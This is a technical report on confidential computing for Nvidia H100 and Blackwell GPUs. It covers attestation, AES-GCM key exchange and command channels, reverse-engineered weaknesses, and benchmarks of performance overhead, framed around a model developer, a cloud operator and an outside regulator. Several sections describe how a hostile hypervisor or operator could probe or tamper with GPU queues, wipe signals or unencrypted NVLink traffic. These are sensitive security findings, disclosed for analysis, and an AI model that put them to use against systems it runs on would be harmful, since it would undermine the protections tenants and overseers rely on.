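# Confidential computing on GPUs: maturity, performance cost and the conflict with outside verification

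## What a trusted execution environment protects, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-enforced area of a computer whose code and data the machine's owner and system software cannot read or alter. Confidential computing means running sensitive work inside one. Processor makers have sold versions of this technology for about ten years. Nvidia later added it to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, starting with the H100 in its Hopper generation and continuing in the Blackwell generation. Turning on confidential computing (CC) mode on these GPUs blocks the host machine from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the processor.

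The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, defines a TEE by three assurances in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Unauthorised parties cannot view data while it is in use, change that data, or change the code that processes it. The assurance about code gets less attention than the one about secrecy, but it gives people a reason to believe the output. If nobody could tamper with the code or the data, the output is what that code produces from that data.

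### A secret model on rented machines

Suppose a developer has trained a language model and wants to sell answers from it. The model's value is in its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training and fine-tuning alone at tens of millions of dollars. The developer owns no data centre, so it rents GPUs from a cloud provider. The provider is the operator, meaning whoever owns or runs the machine, and the developer is the tenant, meaning whoever runs a workload on it. On an ordinary rented server, an administrator working for the operator could read the weights directly from memory.

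If the developer has promised to serve only the version of the model that passed a safety test, a regulator may want to check that it does. The regulator is an outside verifier, a third party that wants to know what was computed but has neither the machine nor the model.

The same technology also serves the reverse arrangement. In Nvidia's reference architecture of June 2026, the model company ships its weights in encrypted form to machines that its customer controls. This keeps the customer's prompts and documents from the model company, and the weights from the customer. The architecture's *Trust & Threat Model* page has a table of seven parties, from the model provider to the end user, showing what each one controls and what it should not be trusted with. The table has no row for a regulator or any other outside verifier, though the surrounding text says some deployments may call for a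 third-party audit. Nvidia designed the product for two businesses that distrust each other, so a third party who distrusts both has to rely on protections designed for them.

### Data in use and the confidential virtual machine

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use in memory while a program works on it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. Encrypting data in use is harder because a processor normally needs unencrypted data to compute. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, avoids this problem, but Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, with simple image recognition taking minutes. It also gives no assurance that the machine ran the right computation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds less overhead because it leaves data unencrypted inside the chip and blocks access to it from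 outside the environment.

Cloud operators usually rent out virtual machines (VMs), which are simulated computers that share a physical server but each run their own operating system. Software called the hypervisor creates the VMs and divides memory and processor time among them. The hypervisor and any administrator who controls it can ordinarily access everything inside the VMs. In a confidential VM, the processor protects the VM's memory from the hypervisor. The two versions that matter for Nvidia's GPUs are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, which work in broadly similar ways.

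In Intel's version, described in Intel (2026), an encryption engine sits between the processor and the memory chips, so data is encrypted whenever it leaves the processor and decrypted when it returns to the processor's caches. The processor can hold many keys at once and reserves some of them for confidential VMs. Encryption alone is not enough, because the hypervisor runs on the same processor and can make it fetch any address. The hardware therefore marks each small unit of memory that belongs to a confidential VM. When software outside the protected mode reads a marked unit, it gets a fixed, meaningless pattern. Intel withholds even the ciphertext because a hypervisor might learn something from how it changes. The Linux kernel's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that a small piece of Intel software sits between host and guest and manages the separation.

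Protecting a whole virtual machine lets existing programs run unchanged, but the tenant has to trust everything inside it. Intel's older SGX technology protected a single process, with much less code in the protected area. With TDX, as Chrapek and colleagues point out, the protected area contains an entire operating system and its services, along with any flaws in them.

### The parts of the machine, and how they talk

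The processor, or CPU, runs the operating system and sends commands to the GPU. The GPU does most of the arithmetic and keeps the model's weights in its own memory, which is in the same package as the chip. The two communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for devices inside a server. A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results directly over NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection.

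Devices on PCIe normally use direct memory access, which lets a GPU read and write the server's main memory without the processor handling each byte. A confidential VM blocks this by default, since a device could otherwise read everything the processor is protecting. Software instead copies encrypted data through a bounce buffer, a stretch of unprotected memory. In the example, the weights travel from disk into the confidential VM, through the bounce buffer and over PCIe to the GPU. The GPUs then pass each other results computed from the weights over NVLink. Someone with a probe, or a hostile hypervisor, might attack at any of these steps.

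For the traffic between processor and GPU, Nvidia uses AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also exposes any change to it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the arrangement. Both ends share a secret 256-bit key *K*. Each message also gets a 96-bit number, the initialisation vector or IV, which acts as a counter and goes up by one every time. The sender splits the message into 16-byte blocks and combines each block *P* with a pseudorandom block computed from the key, the IV and the block's position *i*:

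*Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(IV, i)*

Here ⊕ means flipping the bits of one block wherever the other has a 1. The sender then uses the key to compute a short tag over the result, and the receiver recomputes it. If an attacker changed even one bit in transit, the tags differ and the receiver rejects the message.

The counter must never repeat under the same key. If it did, two messages would be encrypted with the same pseudorandom blocks, and an eavesdropper could combine the ciphertexts to cancel those blocks out, leaving *P ⊕ P′*, the two plain messages mixed together with no key protecting them. There are 2⁹⁶ possible values, and Nvidia's software replaces the key before they run out. The counter also prevents replay, where an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. The receiver uses its own counter value, not one supplied by the sender, and that value has already moved on, so the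 old message fails the check. This means the receiver must decrypt messages in the order the sender encrypted them.

Intel's memory encryption uses a different mode, AES-XTS, which has no such counter. Writing the same data twice to the same address under the same key therefore produces the same ciphertext.

### How a remote customer checks the machine

A trusted execution environment does not protect a developer who sends its decryption key to an impostor. A dishonest operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, call it confidential, and wait for the key. Attestation addresses this problem by having the hardware produce a signed report of which device, firmware and software are running.

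*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the usual terms. The attester is the machine under examination. The relying party, here the developer, must decide whether to trust that machine. The "verifier" appraises the evidence and is typically a service run by the chip maker or the tenant. "Attestation service" is a safer name for it, because "verifier" could be confused with the regulator in the example, which is unrelated to this service.

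Nvidia's 2023 white paper on the H100 sets out the GPU's side in detail, and Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* joins it to the processor's side for the case of a secret model. In order:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on the GPU, a different one for each chip. It keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one.
2. When the machine starts, the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. On the processor's side, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, so that a read-only first stage measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
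3. The relying party's side issues a challenge: a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce.
4. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it. It signs with a key that it derives at each full reset and that the fused key vouches for. The confidential VM collects a similar report from the processor, tied to the same nonce, so that the operator cannot pass off last month's report as today's.
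5. The attestation service follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's own, checks that Nvidia has revoked none of them, and compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that the approved firmware and driver ought to produce.
6. If everything matches, a key service releases the decryption key into the confidential VM. Only now can anything on that machine read the weights.

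A site with no internet connection can do step 5 locally, but its list of revoked certificates may be out of date. This matters because revocation is the only remedy once a chip's signing key has leaked.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains that the operator loads the virtual machine's initial image unencrypted and could read any secret in it. The image therefore must not contain secrets, and the virtual machine must receive them only after attestation.

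### What a valid report establishes

If the signing keys have stayed inside the chips, a valid report establishes that a genuine device, running known firmware in a known mode, recently signed a statement about the software that started on it. A tenant learns much more from this than from the operator's word. But the report establishes less than it seems to, and this limitation matters more to an outside verifier than to the tenant.

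The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that measurements mostly describe the state at launch. If somebody breaks into the workload an hour later through a software flaw, attestation will not detect it. Once the flaw becomes known, the relying party can refuse the vulnerable version, but by then the break-in may already have happened.

In many deployments, the measurements cover only the virtual machine's image, so any application could be running inside it. The same Consortium paper describes a data centre full of identical virtual machines, all with the same measurement, each due to receive a different job. It calls for extending the chain of measurements to the application and disabling interactive logins so that nobody can change things afterwards. ANSSI doubts that customers of the big clouds can do this. The cloud provider often supplies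 the firmware that boots the confidential VM, and the customer can neither inspect nor replace it. Software can also add memory pages after launch that no measurement covers. As of October 2025, ANSSI judged it impossible to attest every step of the boot chain on the clouds' confidential VMs.

Even a complete measurement shows only that the software is the version somebody approved, not that they read the code carefully. Nvidia says its architecture does not protect against threats such as a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, or an application that logs its users' data. A matching hash is therefore useful to the regulator in the example only if the regulator, or somebody it trusts, has examined the software behind the hash.

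An attestation report covers only the device that signed it, which is the most serious limit for an outside verifier. The developer could present flawless reports from a thousand GPUs and run the forbidden model on fifty others, which attestation would not reveal if nobody asked about them. The developer could also have run something else on the same thousand GPUs an hour earlier.

Unique keys do at least let an inspector notice when the same chip appears twice. An inspector counting chips would want to keep this traceability, but the Consortium treats it as a privacy problem and describes cryptographic schemes that remove it.

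### Which attackers Nvidia has in mind

Nertney and Mandakolathur say CC mode is meant to withstand software attacks, basic physical attacks, attempts to roll software back to an older, weaker version, attacks on the cryptography, and the rollback or replay of data. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope. Excluding denial of service is reasonable, because the operator can cut the power and a tenant who rents a machine has to rely on the operator to keep it running.

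The line between basic and sophisticated attacks is harder to draw. Nvidia says it aims to prevent interposers, devices inserted into a connection to record what passes, from extracting any information from PCIe or the server's memory bus. The Consortium's 2022 analysis counts bus monitoring as basic, along with pulling out chilled memory chips to read them elsewhere and plugging an attack device into a port. It says sophisticated attacks typically need long-term or invasive access, and its examples are scraping a chip open and probing it with an electron microscope. An interposer that sits on a memory bus for a month seems to fit both descriptions, and the operator could leave one there because it owns the building.

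*Trust & Threat Model*, the more recent document, excludes "side channels, or physical attack", without limiting which physical attacks it means. (Side channels are indirect clues such as timing or power use.) Nvidia may have narrowed its promise, or it may have left out a word by mistake. A tenant would be safer planning for the narrower promise. ANSSI says vendors explicitly place physical attacks outside their security target, and it tells users not to rely on confidential computing if they consider the cloud provider potentially hostile. It also considers the technology too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, although vendors claim to stop such an attacker. It still recommends switching the feature on as an extra layer of protection.

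These positions are closer than they look. The Consortium itself aims to make spying by the machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", and it adds that states and some academic institutions may weigh the economics differently. That standard gives the developer in the example decent protection against a curious employee of the cloud provider, but poor protection against a government that has seized the data centre.

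A tenant who no longer has to trust the operator must instead trust Nvidia, and Intel or AMD, to have built the chips properly and guarded the factory keys. Outsiders have limited means of checking this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct a coherent picture of the GPU's design before it could test the protections. Two companies may accept this reliance on the chipmakers, but rival states might not.

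The developer will want to know how much confidential computing slows a workload. Encrypting, copying and checking everything that passes between processor and GPU takes time, and the slowdown depends on how the workload is built and which generation of hardware it runs on. The regulator will want to know whether hiding a computation from the operator helps or hinders an outsider who needs to know what was computed. An operator who cannot see into its own machines cannot tell anyone what ran on them, so the hiding may keep outsiders from finding out too. But the same hardware can sign statements that are harder to fake than an operator's logs.

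## How the Nvidia H100 extends protection to the GPU

The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. Nvidia opened the feature for early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024. The main difficulty is that the confidential VM blocks devices such as the GPU from its private memory. The GPU cannot compute on encrypted data, so the weights, prompts and program must be unencrypted in its own memory. To get there, they cross a PCIe connection where the operator can record or alter the data.

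### Moving one block of weights

Intel and AMD let a confidential VM mark some of its memory pages as shared. The processor does not protect shared pages, so both the GPU and the hypervisor can access them. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, puts the bounce buffer in these pages.

When an H100 starts in CC mode, it sets aside most of its memory (90% in an example from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*) as the "compute protected region". A hardware firewall blocks the host from this region. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by Nvidia and Microsoft, the units that do the arithmetic cannot read or write outside the region, and the copy engines, which move data in and out, can do so only with encryption switched on. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU therefore cannot write the weights where the host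 could read them.

Suppose the developer's program sends a block of weights to the GPU.

1. The driver takes the block in private memory and encrypts it with AES-GCM, using the session key for that direction and the current counter value, and computes the tag.
2. The driver copies the ciphertext and the tag into the bounce buffer, and the counter on its side goes up by one.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them over PCIe by direct memory access.
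4. The copy engine checks the tag, using its own copy of the key and its own counter. If the check fails, so does the transfer.
5. If the check passes, the decrypted block goes into the protected region and the GPU's counter goes up by one too.

Results come back the same way in reverse. The copy engine encrypts them and writes them to the bounce buffer, then the driver copies them into private memory and decrypts them there. Transfers in this direction use a different key.

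The operator can watch the bounce buffer but sees only ciphertext, how much there is and when it arrives. The operator can also corrupt or delete the ciphertext, which stops the work without changing the answer. The CPU does its share of the encryption in software, which limits how fast data can reach the GPU.

Most programs run unchanged because the driver handles all this for them. The unsupported functions, which fill several pages of Nvidia's release notes (2025), are mainly those that give a device direct access to memory that CC mode closes off. For example, CC mode does not allow GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Training runs spread over many servers often rely on it.

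### Where the keys come from

Both ends need the same secret keys before any of this can happen, and they have to agree on them over a connection that the operator controls. The agreement is one step in a longer start-up sequence, which Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud set out and the *Demystified* paper fills in:

1. The host writes the chosen mode into a small memory chip attached to the GPU, then resets the GPU so that the mode takes effect.
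2. The GPU's foundation security processor starts. Its built-in code checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks the signature as well.
3. The firmware wipes the GPU's memory and state, raises the firewall and only then opens the PCIe connection.
4. The driver in the confidential VM hands over the firmware for the GPU system processor, which manages the GPU's resources. The foundation security processor checks the signature before letting it run. The system processor in turn checks and starts SEC2, a smaller processor that handles security tasks.
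5. The driver and the system processor open a session using SPDM, the protocol by which a device proves its identity and agrees session keys with the host.
6. The tenant's software collects the attestation report and checks it, or sends it to a service that does.
7. The tenant's side marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept work.

Step 5 uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. In its textbook form, the driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ*, and the GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ*, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret, so both arrive at *gᵃᵇ*. Someone recording the PCIe traffic has *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* but no practical way to compute *gᵃᵇ* from them. A hostile hypervisor could still intercept the messages and run a separate exchange with each side while impersonating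 the other. SPDM counters this by authenticating the GPU, whose identity is based on the key in its fuses.

The two sides derive 44 working keys from the shared secret. Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the drivers. The system processor has six more, for commands, memory transfers and fault reports, and SEC2 has the remaining six. Stealing the shared secret would open every path, rather than the single path opened by one working key.

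The host, which the tenant does not trust, chooses the mode in step 1. This is safe only because the attestation report records the mode. Besides "on" and "off", the GPU has a developer setting that sends data along the same paths as CC mode but with the protections switched off. A proper attestation check fails in this setting, but a tenant who skipped the check might not notice the difference.

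The ready flag in step 7 lets the GPU accept work, but it is not evidence that anyone checked the GPU. Nvidia's attestation software normally sets the flag after a good report, but according to the release notes, users can also set it by hand. This is a small problem for the developer, who would only be deceiving itself by skipping the check. A regulator would have to send its own fresh challenge and examine the report, because the party running the workload controls the flag.

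The session lasts until the next reset. In CC mode, the driver can load only once each time the GPU starts, so if the driver exits, the GPU stays locked until someone resets it. The reset destroys the keys and wipes the memory before the next tenant can use the machine.

### Sending a command

The GPU needs instructions as well as data. In GPU programming, a kernel is a program that runs across many of the GPU's cores at once (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). To start a kernel on an ordinary machine, the driver writes a list of commands into memory that both the CPU and the GPU can access, adds the list's address to a queue, and writes to a "doorbell" register. The GPU then fetches the list and executes the commands.

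A hypervisor that could edit this list could make the GPU run different code on the developer's data, so commands need as much protection as the weights. But encrypting every command would be circular, because the GPU needs a command telling it to decrypt before it can act on an encrypted one.

Commands enter the protected region through SEC2. The *Demystified* paper traced this process for memory-management commands, such as those that move pages between the processor and the GPU. During set-up, the driver sends SEC2 a batch of unencrypted commands with a signature made from a shared key. These commands are standard and contain no secrets, so they only need protection against tampering. SEC2 checks the signature and creates 16 launch channels, whose queues are inside the protected region, where the host cannot access them. Each channel contains a fixed instruction to decrypt the next launcher,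 a short set of commands that the driver writes for each job.

From then on, the driver submits a job by encrypting the list of commands and a launcher that specifies where the list is, then leaving both in the bounce buffer. The channel's fixed instruction decrypts the launcher into the protected region. The launcher decrypts the list, queues it on another copy engine and starts it. A companion channel then resets the launch channel for the next job, and the GPU leaves an encrypted completion marker in the bounce buffer for the driver. An ordinary submission needs none of these extra steps, and their number doesn't depend on the size of the job.

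The researchers could not trace how a computation is launched in the same detail, because Nvidia's CUDA driver, which handles the launch, is closed source. They saw the driver fetch keys for both SEC2 and the copy engines. From this they infer that a kernel's code travels like any other bulk data, while its arguments and launch settings go encrypted to a security processor, probably SEC2, which checks and decrypts them just before the kernel runs. Nvidia says the driver encrypts and signs all command buffers and kernels before they cross PCIe, which supports the broad picture but does not confirm the route.

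### What the H100 leaves unencrypted

Everything in the GPU's own memory is plaintext. Unlike the server's main memory, it has no exposed wires to tap or chips to pull out, because it shares a package with the GPU. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Nvidia considers this beyond everyday attack tools and relies on access control alone to protect the memory. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU compute at full speed on data it already holds. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card has separate memory chips outside the package, where they are easier to reach, so the card encrypts the traffic to them, according to the release notes.

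No encryption backs up the firewall, so the protection depends on it. *Demystified* tested part of the firewall from the position of a hostile host, on one H100 with CC mode off and another with it on. The test read every four-byte slot in the 16-megabyte window through which a host normally reaches the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million reads per GPU. With CC mode off, 7.94% of the slots returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and only 1,042 slots still returned a value. Nvidia does not publish what those registers do. Some have to stay open so that the operator can manage the card, but outsiders cannot tell whether all 1,042 do, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain them.

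### Eight GPUs in Protected PCIe mode

When a large model is spread over several GPUs, the traffic between them needs protecting too. In the design that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented in 2023, the sending GPU would have encrypted its data and written it over NVLink to a bounce buffer in the unprotected part of the receiving GPU's memory. The receiving GPU would then have decrypted the data into its protected region.

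Nvidia's early software limited each confidential VM to one GPU. A later multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, leaves NVLink unencrypted for performance reasons, according to Nvidia's announcement. Traffic between the processor and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers.

The mode works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic, and all twelve must belong to a single confidential VM. This restriction partly makes up for the lack of encryption, because no other tenant has a GPU on the same network that could be used to spy on the traffic. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so the tenant can check the configuration of both. The remaining attackers are those with physical access to the links between the chips.

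Protected PCIe relies on such people being rare or giving up. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, but gave reasons why this would be hard. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment to decode its signals may be difficult to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach a monitor, which might disturb the signals enough for the user to notice slowdowns or corrupted data. The reply called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

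These reasons may suffice against a technician with a few minutes alone in the server room. They are much less convincing against the operator as an organisation, which can take a server out of service, modify the board and put it back before the tenant arrives. A tap on NVLink would record intermediate results computed from the prompts and the weights. Unencrypted traffic also carries no tag that would expose tampering, so anyone who could insert data as well as read it could change what the model computes while every attestation report stayed valid. A regulator who suspects the operator should therefore treat a Protected PCIe machine as weaker evidence than a single H100 in CC mode, where the weights, prompts and results carry a tag whenever they leave the package.

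Protected PCIe mode also has a smaller weakness in how it handles keys. Nvidia's software can replace the encryption key during a long session on a single H100, but not in this mode. Nvidia warns in its August 2025 release notes that an attacker with privileged access could collect ciphertext and try to break the key. The only remedy is to shut down the confidential VM and start it again. If a counter runs out before then, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is better than reusing a counter value.

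Nvidia's warning about this is odd, since a full 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second. Probably only part of the number counts messages. The release notes call it "deterministic", and in the standard deterministic version of AES-GCM, one part of the number identifies the sender while the rest counts up. This split would also explain how several channels on the same copy engine can share a key without ever using the same value twice.

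### What outsiders found, and what they could not check

Much of the detail above comes from a team at IBM Research and Ohio State University, because Nvidia has published little of it. Only the driver code that runs in the operating system's kernel was open source, so the team added logging to it to see what passed between the drivers and the GPU. The researchers who built an earlier system, PipeLLM, had found that the closed CUDA driver calls OpenSSL, a public encryption library, so the team substituted a modified copy of the library and recorded each call. They compared the results with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts, and labelled what remained uncertain as speculation.

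None of the weaknesses they reported exposes a model's weights or a user's prompts. In their conference slides on the work, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) conclude that the system secures bulk data "but not always the context around it".

The clearest example is the channel that carries management commands from the driver to the GPU's system processor. The driver encrypts the commands but not the queue's bookkeeping data, which includes a table of addresses for everything in the queue. The table's first entry is its own address, so a hostile hypervisor can find it even in a large memory by scanning for a page that begins with its own address. The hypervisor can then see which entries are active and how many parts each command has. For some commands, the number of parts reveals the type.

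The researchers also argue from the queue's layout that an attacker could change its read and write pointers, so that the GPU might skip, repeat or reorder commands. If every command on this channel uses an advancing counter like the one for data, a repeated or misplaced command should fail its check. The attack would then only stop the work, which the attacker could already do by cutting the power.

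Timing also leaks a little information. Among 4,394 small transfers timed between the driver and the system processor, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. An observer who timed a transfer could therefore guess its size, but not its contents.

There is a more awkward gap in how freed GPU memory is wiped. SEC2 wipes it on instructions that the driver signs so that nobody can forge them. But SEC2 cannot encrypt and has no key for protecting messages back to the driver, so its signal that a wipe has finished sits in unprotected memory, where the host can change it. A false signal might lead the driver to treat memory as clean too early. The damage looks limited, since a full reset wipes the GPU before another tenant gets it, but the researchers could find no reason for the omission and want Nvidia to explain it.

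The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. The paper contains no reply from Nvidia, so it is unclear which of these points the company regards as flaws. Later driver versions have separate keys for wipe commands, where earlier ones reused a general key. One of the new keys is not used yet, and the researchers guess that Nvidia may eventually encrypt the wipe commands with it. When a developer asked on Nvidia's forum how the copy engine and SEC2 work together, the answer in *About CE and SEC2* was that these are internal names and "we do not document these further".

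The firmware is the larger obstacle, because it controls what the GPU measures, which keys it derives and what the firewall lets through, and outsiders cannot read its source. Some of it is also encrypted to defend against attackers, which hinders independent researchers just as much. Attestation identifies the firmware but does not reveal what it does.

It is unclear even which processor produces the attestation report. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 produces it and is the only processor with access to the identity key in the fuses, but in the 2023 talk the foundation security processor appears to do this. The *Demystified* paper notes that this makes no difference to users, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. It does matter to an outside verifier trying to judge how hard it would be to steal the signing key, because Nvidia's public documents don't make clear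 which processor holds it.

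## What confidential computing costs on the H100

Published figures for the overhead of CC mode on the H100 range from under 7% to a slowdown of more than 40 times. Most of the spread comes from differences between workloads. CC mode barely affects arithmetic inside the GPU, but it slows every copy between processor and GPU and every instruction to start work. A language model that stays in GPU memory makes few large copies, so it slows down less than a program that keeps moving data in and out. The largest figure comes from an emulation of encrypted traffic between GPUs, but Nvidia's multi-GPU mode for the H100 does not encrypt that traffic.

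These results all describe the Hopper generation and do not apply directly to newer chips. On Blackwell, for example, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports throughput losses of 13–27% in language model serving.

### Where the extra time goes

The most detailed breakdown of the overhead is in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, which Yang, Sonji and Jog presented at the ISPASS conference in 2025. They ran about three dozen standard GPU programs, from matrix multiplication to graph search, on an H100 NVL attached to Intel processors. They ran each program on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. For the protected runs, they used CC mode's developer setting, which keeps the GPU's performance counters available.

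With confidential computing on, copies between processor and GPU took 5.8 times as long on average, and 19.7 times as long in the worst-affected program. Submitting a kernel, a piece of work for the GPU to run, took 1.42 times as long. Kernels running on data already in GPU memory took only 0.48% longer.

Copies are slow because the driver encrypts them in software, by default on a single processor core. One core in this machine could encrypt 3.36 GB per second, and protected copies peaked at 3.03 GB per second. Submissions are slow because the driver sometimes needs shared memory for its commands. The confidential VM has to hand control to Intel's security module and the hypervisor to get that memory, then wait for control to return. Allocating GPU memory also took almost six times as long, and freeing it took more than ten times as long, though most programs rarely do either.

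### A rule for predicting the slowdown

Yang and colleagues write a program's total running time, in slightly simplified notation, as

*P = (1 − α)M + L + (1 − β)K + O*

*M* is the time spent copying, *L* the time spent submitting kernels and waiting between submissions, *K* the time kernels spend queuing and running, and *O* the time spent on everything else, such as allocating memory. *α* and *β* are the fractions of copying and kernel time, respectively, that overlap with other work and so add nothing to the total.

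CC mode hardly changes how long kernels run. If nothing overlaps and the program allocates its memory once at the start, subtracting the unprotected time from the protected time leaves

*relative cost ≈ (ΔM + ΔL) / P*

where *ΔM* and *ΔL* are the extra copying and submission time, and *P* is the total time without protection. A program can therefore have a low relative cost either because it copies little or because it computes for a long time between copies.

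Measured copy rates turn this into numbers. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, copied 32 MB blocks to an H100 at 55.31 GB per second without CC mode and 5.83 GB per second with it. Suppose the developer's model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 GB in all. Loading it takes 16 / 55.31 = 0.29 seconds without protection and 16 / 5.83 = 2.74 seconds with it, so each load costs about 2.5 seconds more. How much that matters depends on how long the GPU works before it has to load another model:

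| GPU work per load | Total without CC | Total with CC | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600.29 s | 3,602.74 s | 0.07% |
| 1 minute | 60.29 s | 62.74 s | 4% |
| 10 seconds | 10.29 s | 12.74 s | 24% |
| 2 seconds | 2.29 s | 4.74 s | 107% |
| None | 0.29 s | 2.74 s | 849% |

The last row shows the limit at these rates. A program that only copied large blocks would take 9.5 times as long and lose 89% of its throughput. Tan and colleagues measured a loss almost as large, up to 88.2%, when they served OPT-66B. That model's 132 GB of weights do not fit in the H100's 80 GB, so the software had to keep fetching weights from main memory.

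The example leaves out the overlap between copying and computation, which CC mode also reduces. With CC mode off, a program can request a 32 MB copy and resume other work 1.4 microseconds later, while the copy continues in the background. Tan and colleagues found that with CC mode on, the same request blocked the program for 5.25 milliseconds. Software that relied on this overlap therefore slows down more than the raw copy rates suggest.

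The rates also depend on the software. Yang and Jog later found in *LÆGIS* that a newer version of the OpenSSL encryption library raised the copy rate on an H100 from 3.03 to 8.61 GB per second. Yin and Wang measured 10.03 GB per second on an H200, a Hopper chip with more memory. Some of the older overhead figures would probably be lower today on the same hardware, but faster encryption cannot remove all of the overhead. Yin and Wang also sent 32-byte copies from the H200, so small that the amount of data hardly matters. Each copy took about 35 microseconds, and issuing them in sixteen parallel streams did not speed them up.

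### Serving one model that fits in memory

The figure of under 7% comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which tested three language models on a single H100 NVL with CC mode on and off. The tests used vLLM, a common open-source serving program, and prompts from real chatbot conversations. With one request at a time, CC mode slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 6.85% and a 14-billion-parameter Phi model by 4.58%. It did not measurably slow a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On an H200, the three models slowed by 8.84%, 6.24% and 2.29%, respectively.

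The H100 figures fit the rule well. Converted into time per token, the overhead of protection was 0.56 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.69 milliseconds for the 14-billion-parameter one. These overheads were similar, but the larger model took almost twice as long to produce each token, so its percentage overhead was lower.

The near-zero result for the 70-billion-parameter model deserves more caution. Zhu and colleagues compressed its weights to four bits each so that it would fit on one GPU, and it then produced only 2.5 tokens per second. The compressed weights take up about 35 GB, which the H100 NVL can read from its own memory in 9 milliseconds, so memory speed alone would allow around 100 tokens per second. Because each token took 400 milliseconds instead, an added delay of half a millisecond would barely change the measured speed. A faster set-up running the same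 model would probably show a larger percentage loss.

Zhu and colleagues also report that the performance loss approaches zero for long inputs, but their data show a weaker effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the H100, the loss was 7.16% for exchanges of up to 100 tokens and 6.65% for those between 501 and 1,500. For the 14-billion-parameter model on the H200, the loss rose slightly with length. Over this range, model size affected the loss much more than text length did.

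Handling many requests together reduces the performance loss, because one set of submissions then serves the whole batch. Chrapek and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on rented H100s in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the loss fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and inputs grew. They compared a confidential machine type with an ordinary one, so this was not strictly a paired run. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200 with different serving software. Yang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model lost about 12% on single short requests and nothing measurable on batches of 128 long ones.

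In a more recent benchmark, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured a larger slowdown for this kind of work. They rented a single-GPU machine from Google Cloud and sent it requests at a fixed rate, as a live service would receive them. They tested Mistral-7B at ten requests per second and Qwen3-30B-A3B at five. With CC mode on, the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive from Mistral and 27.8% longer from Qwen. Total output fell 15% for Mistral, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17.5% for Qwen, from 994 to 820.

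The paper gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected figure instead of the unprotected one. A buyer can still use those percentages to work out how many more GPUs a confidential service would need to match the ordinary one.

The larger model lost more here, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. This may be because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token. It does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B, so under the rule we would expect a higher relative loss. Wang and colleagues did not profile the machine closely enough to test this explanation.

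The overall overhead, about twice what earlier studies found, is harder to explain. Newer serving software may be part of the reason. Recent versions of vLLM speed up the unprotected service by preparing the next step while results from the last one are still being copied. Yin and Wang found in paired runs on an H200 that CC mode removed this advantage. If the same happened on Google's machine, some of the higher overhead reflects a faster unprotected baseline rather than a slower protected service.

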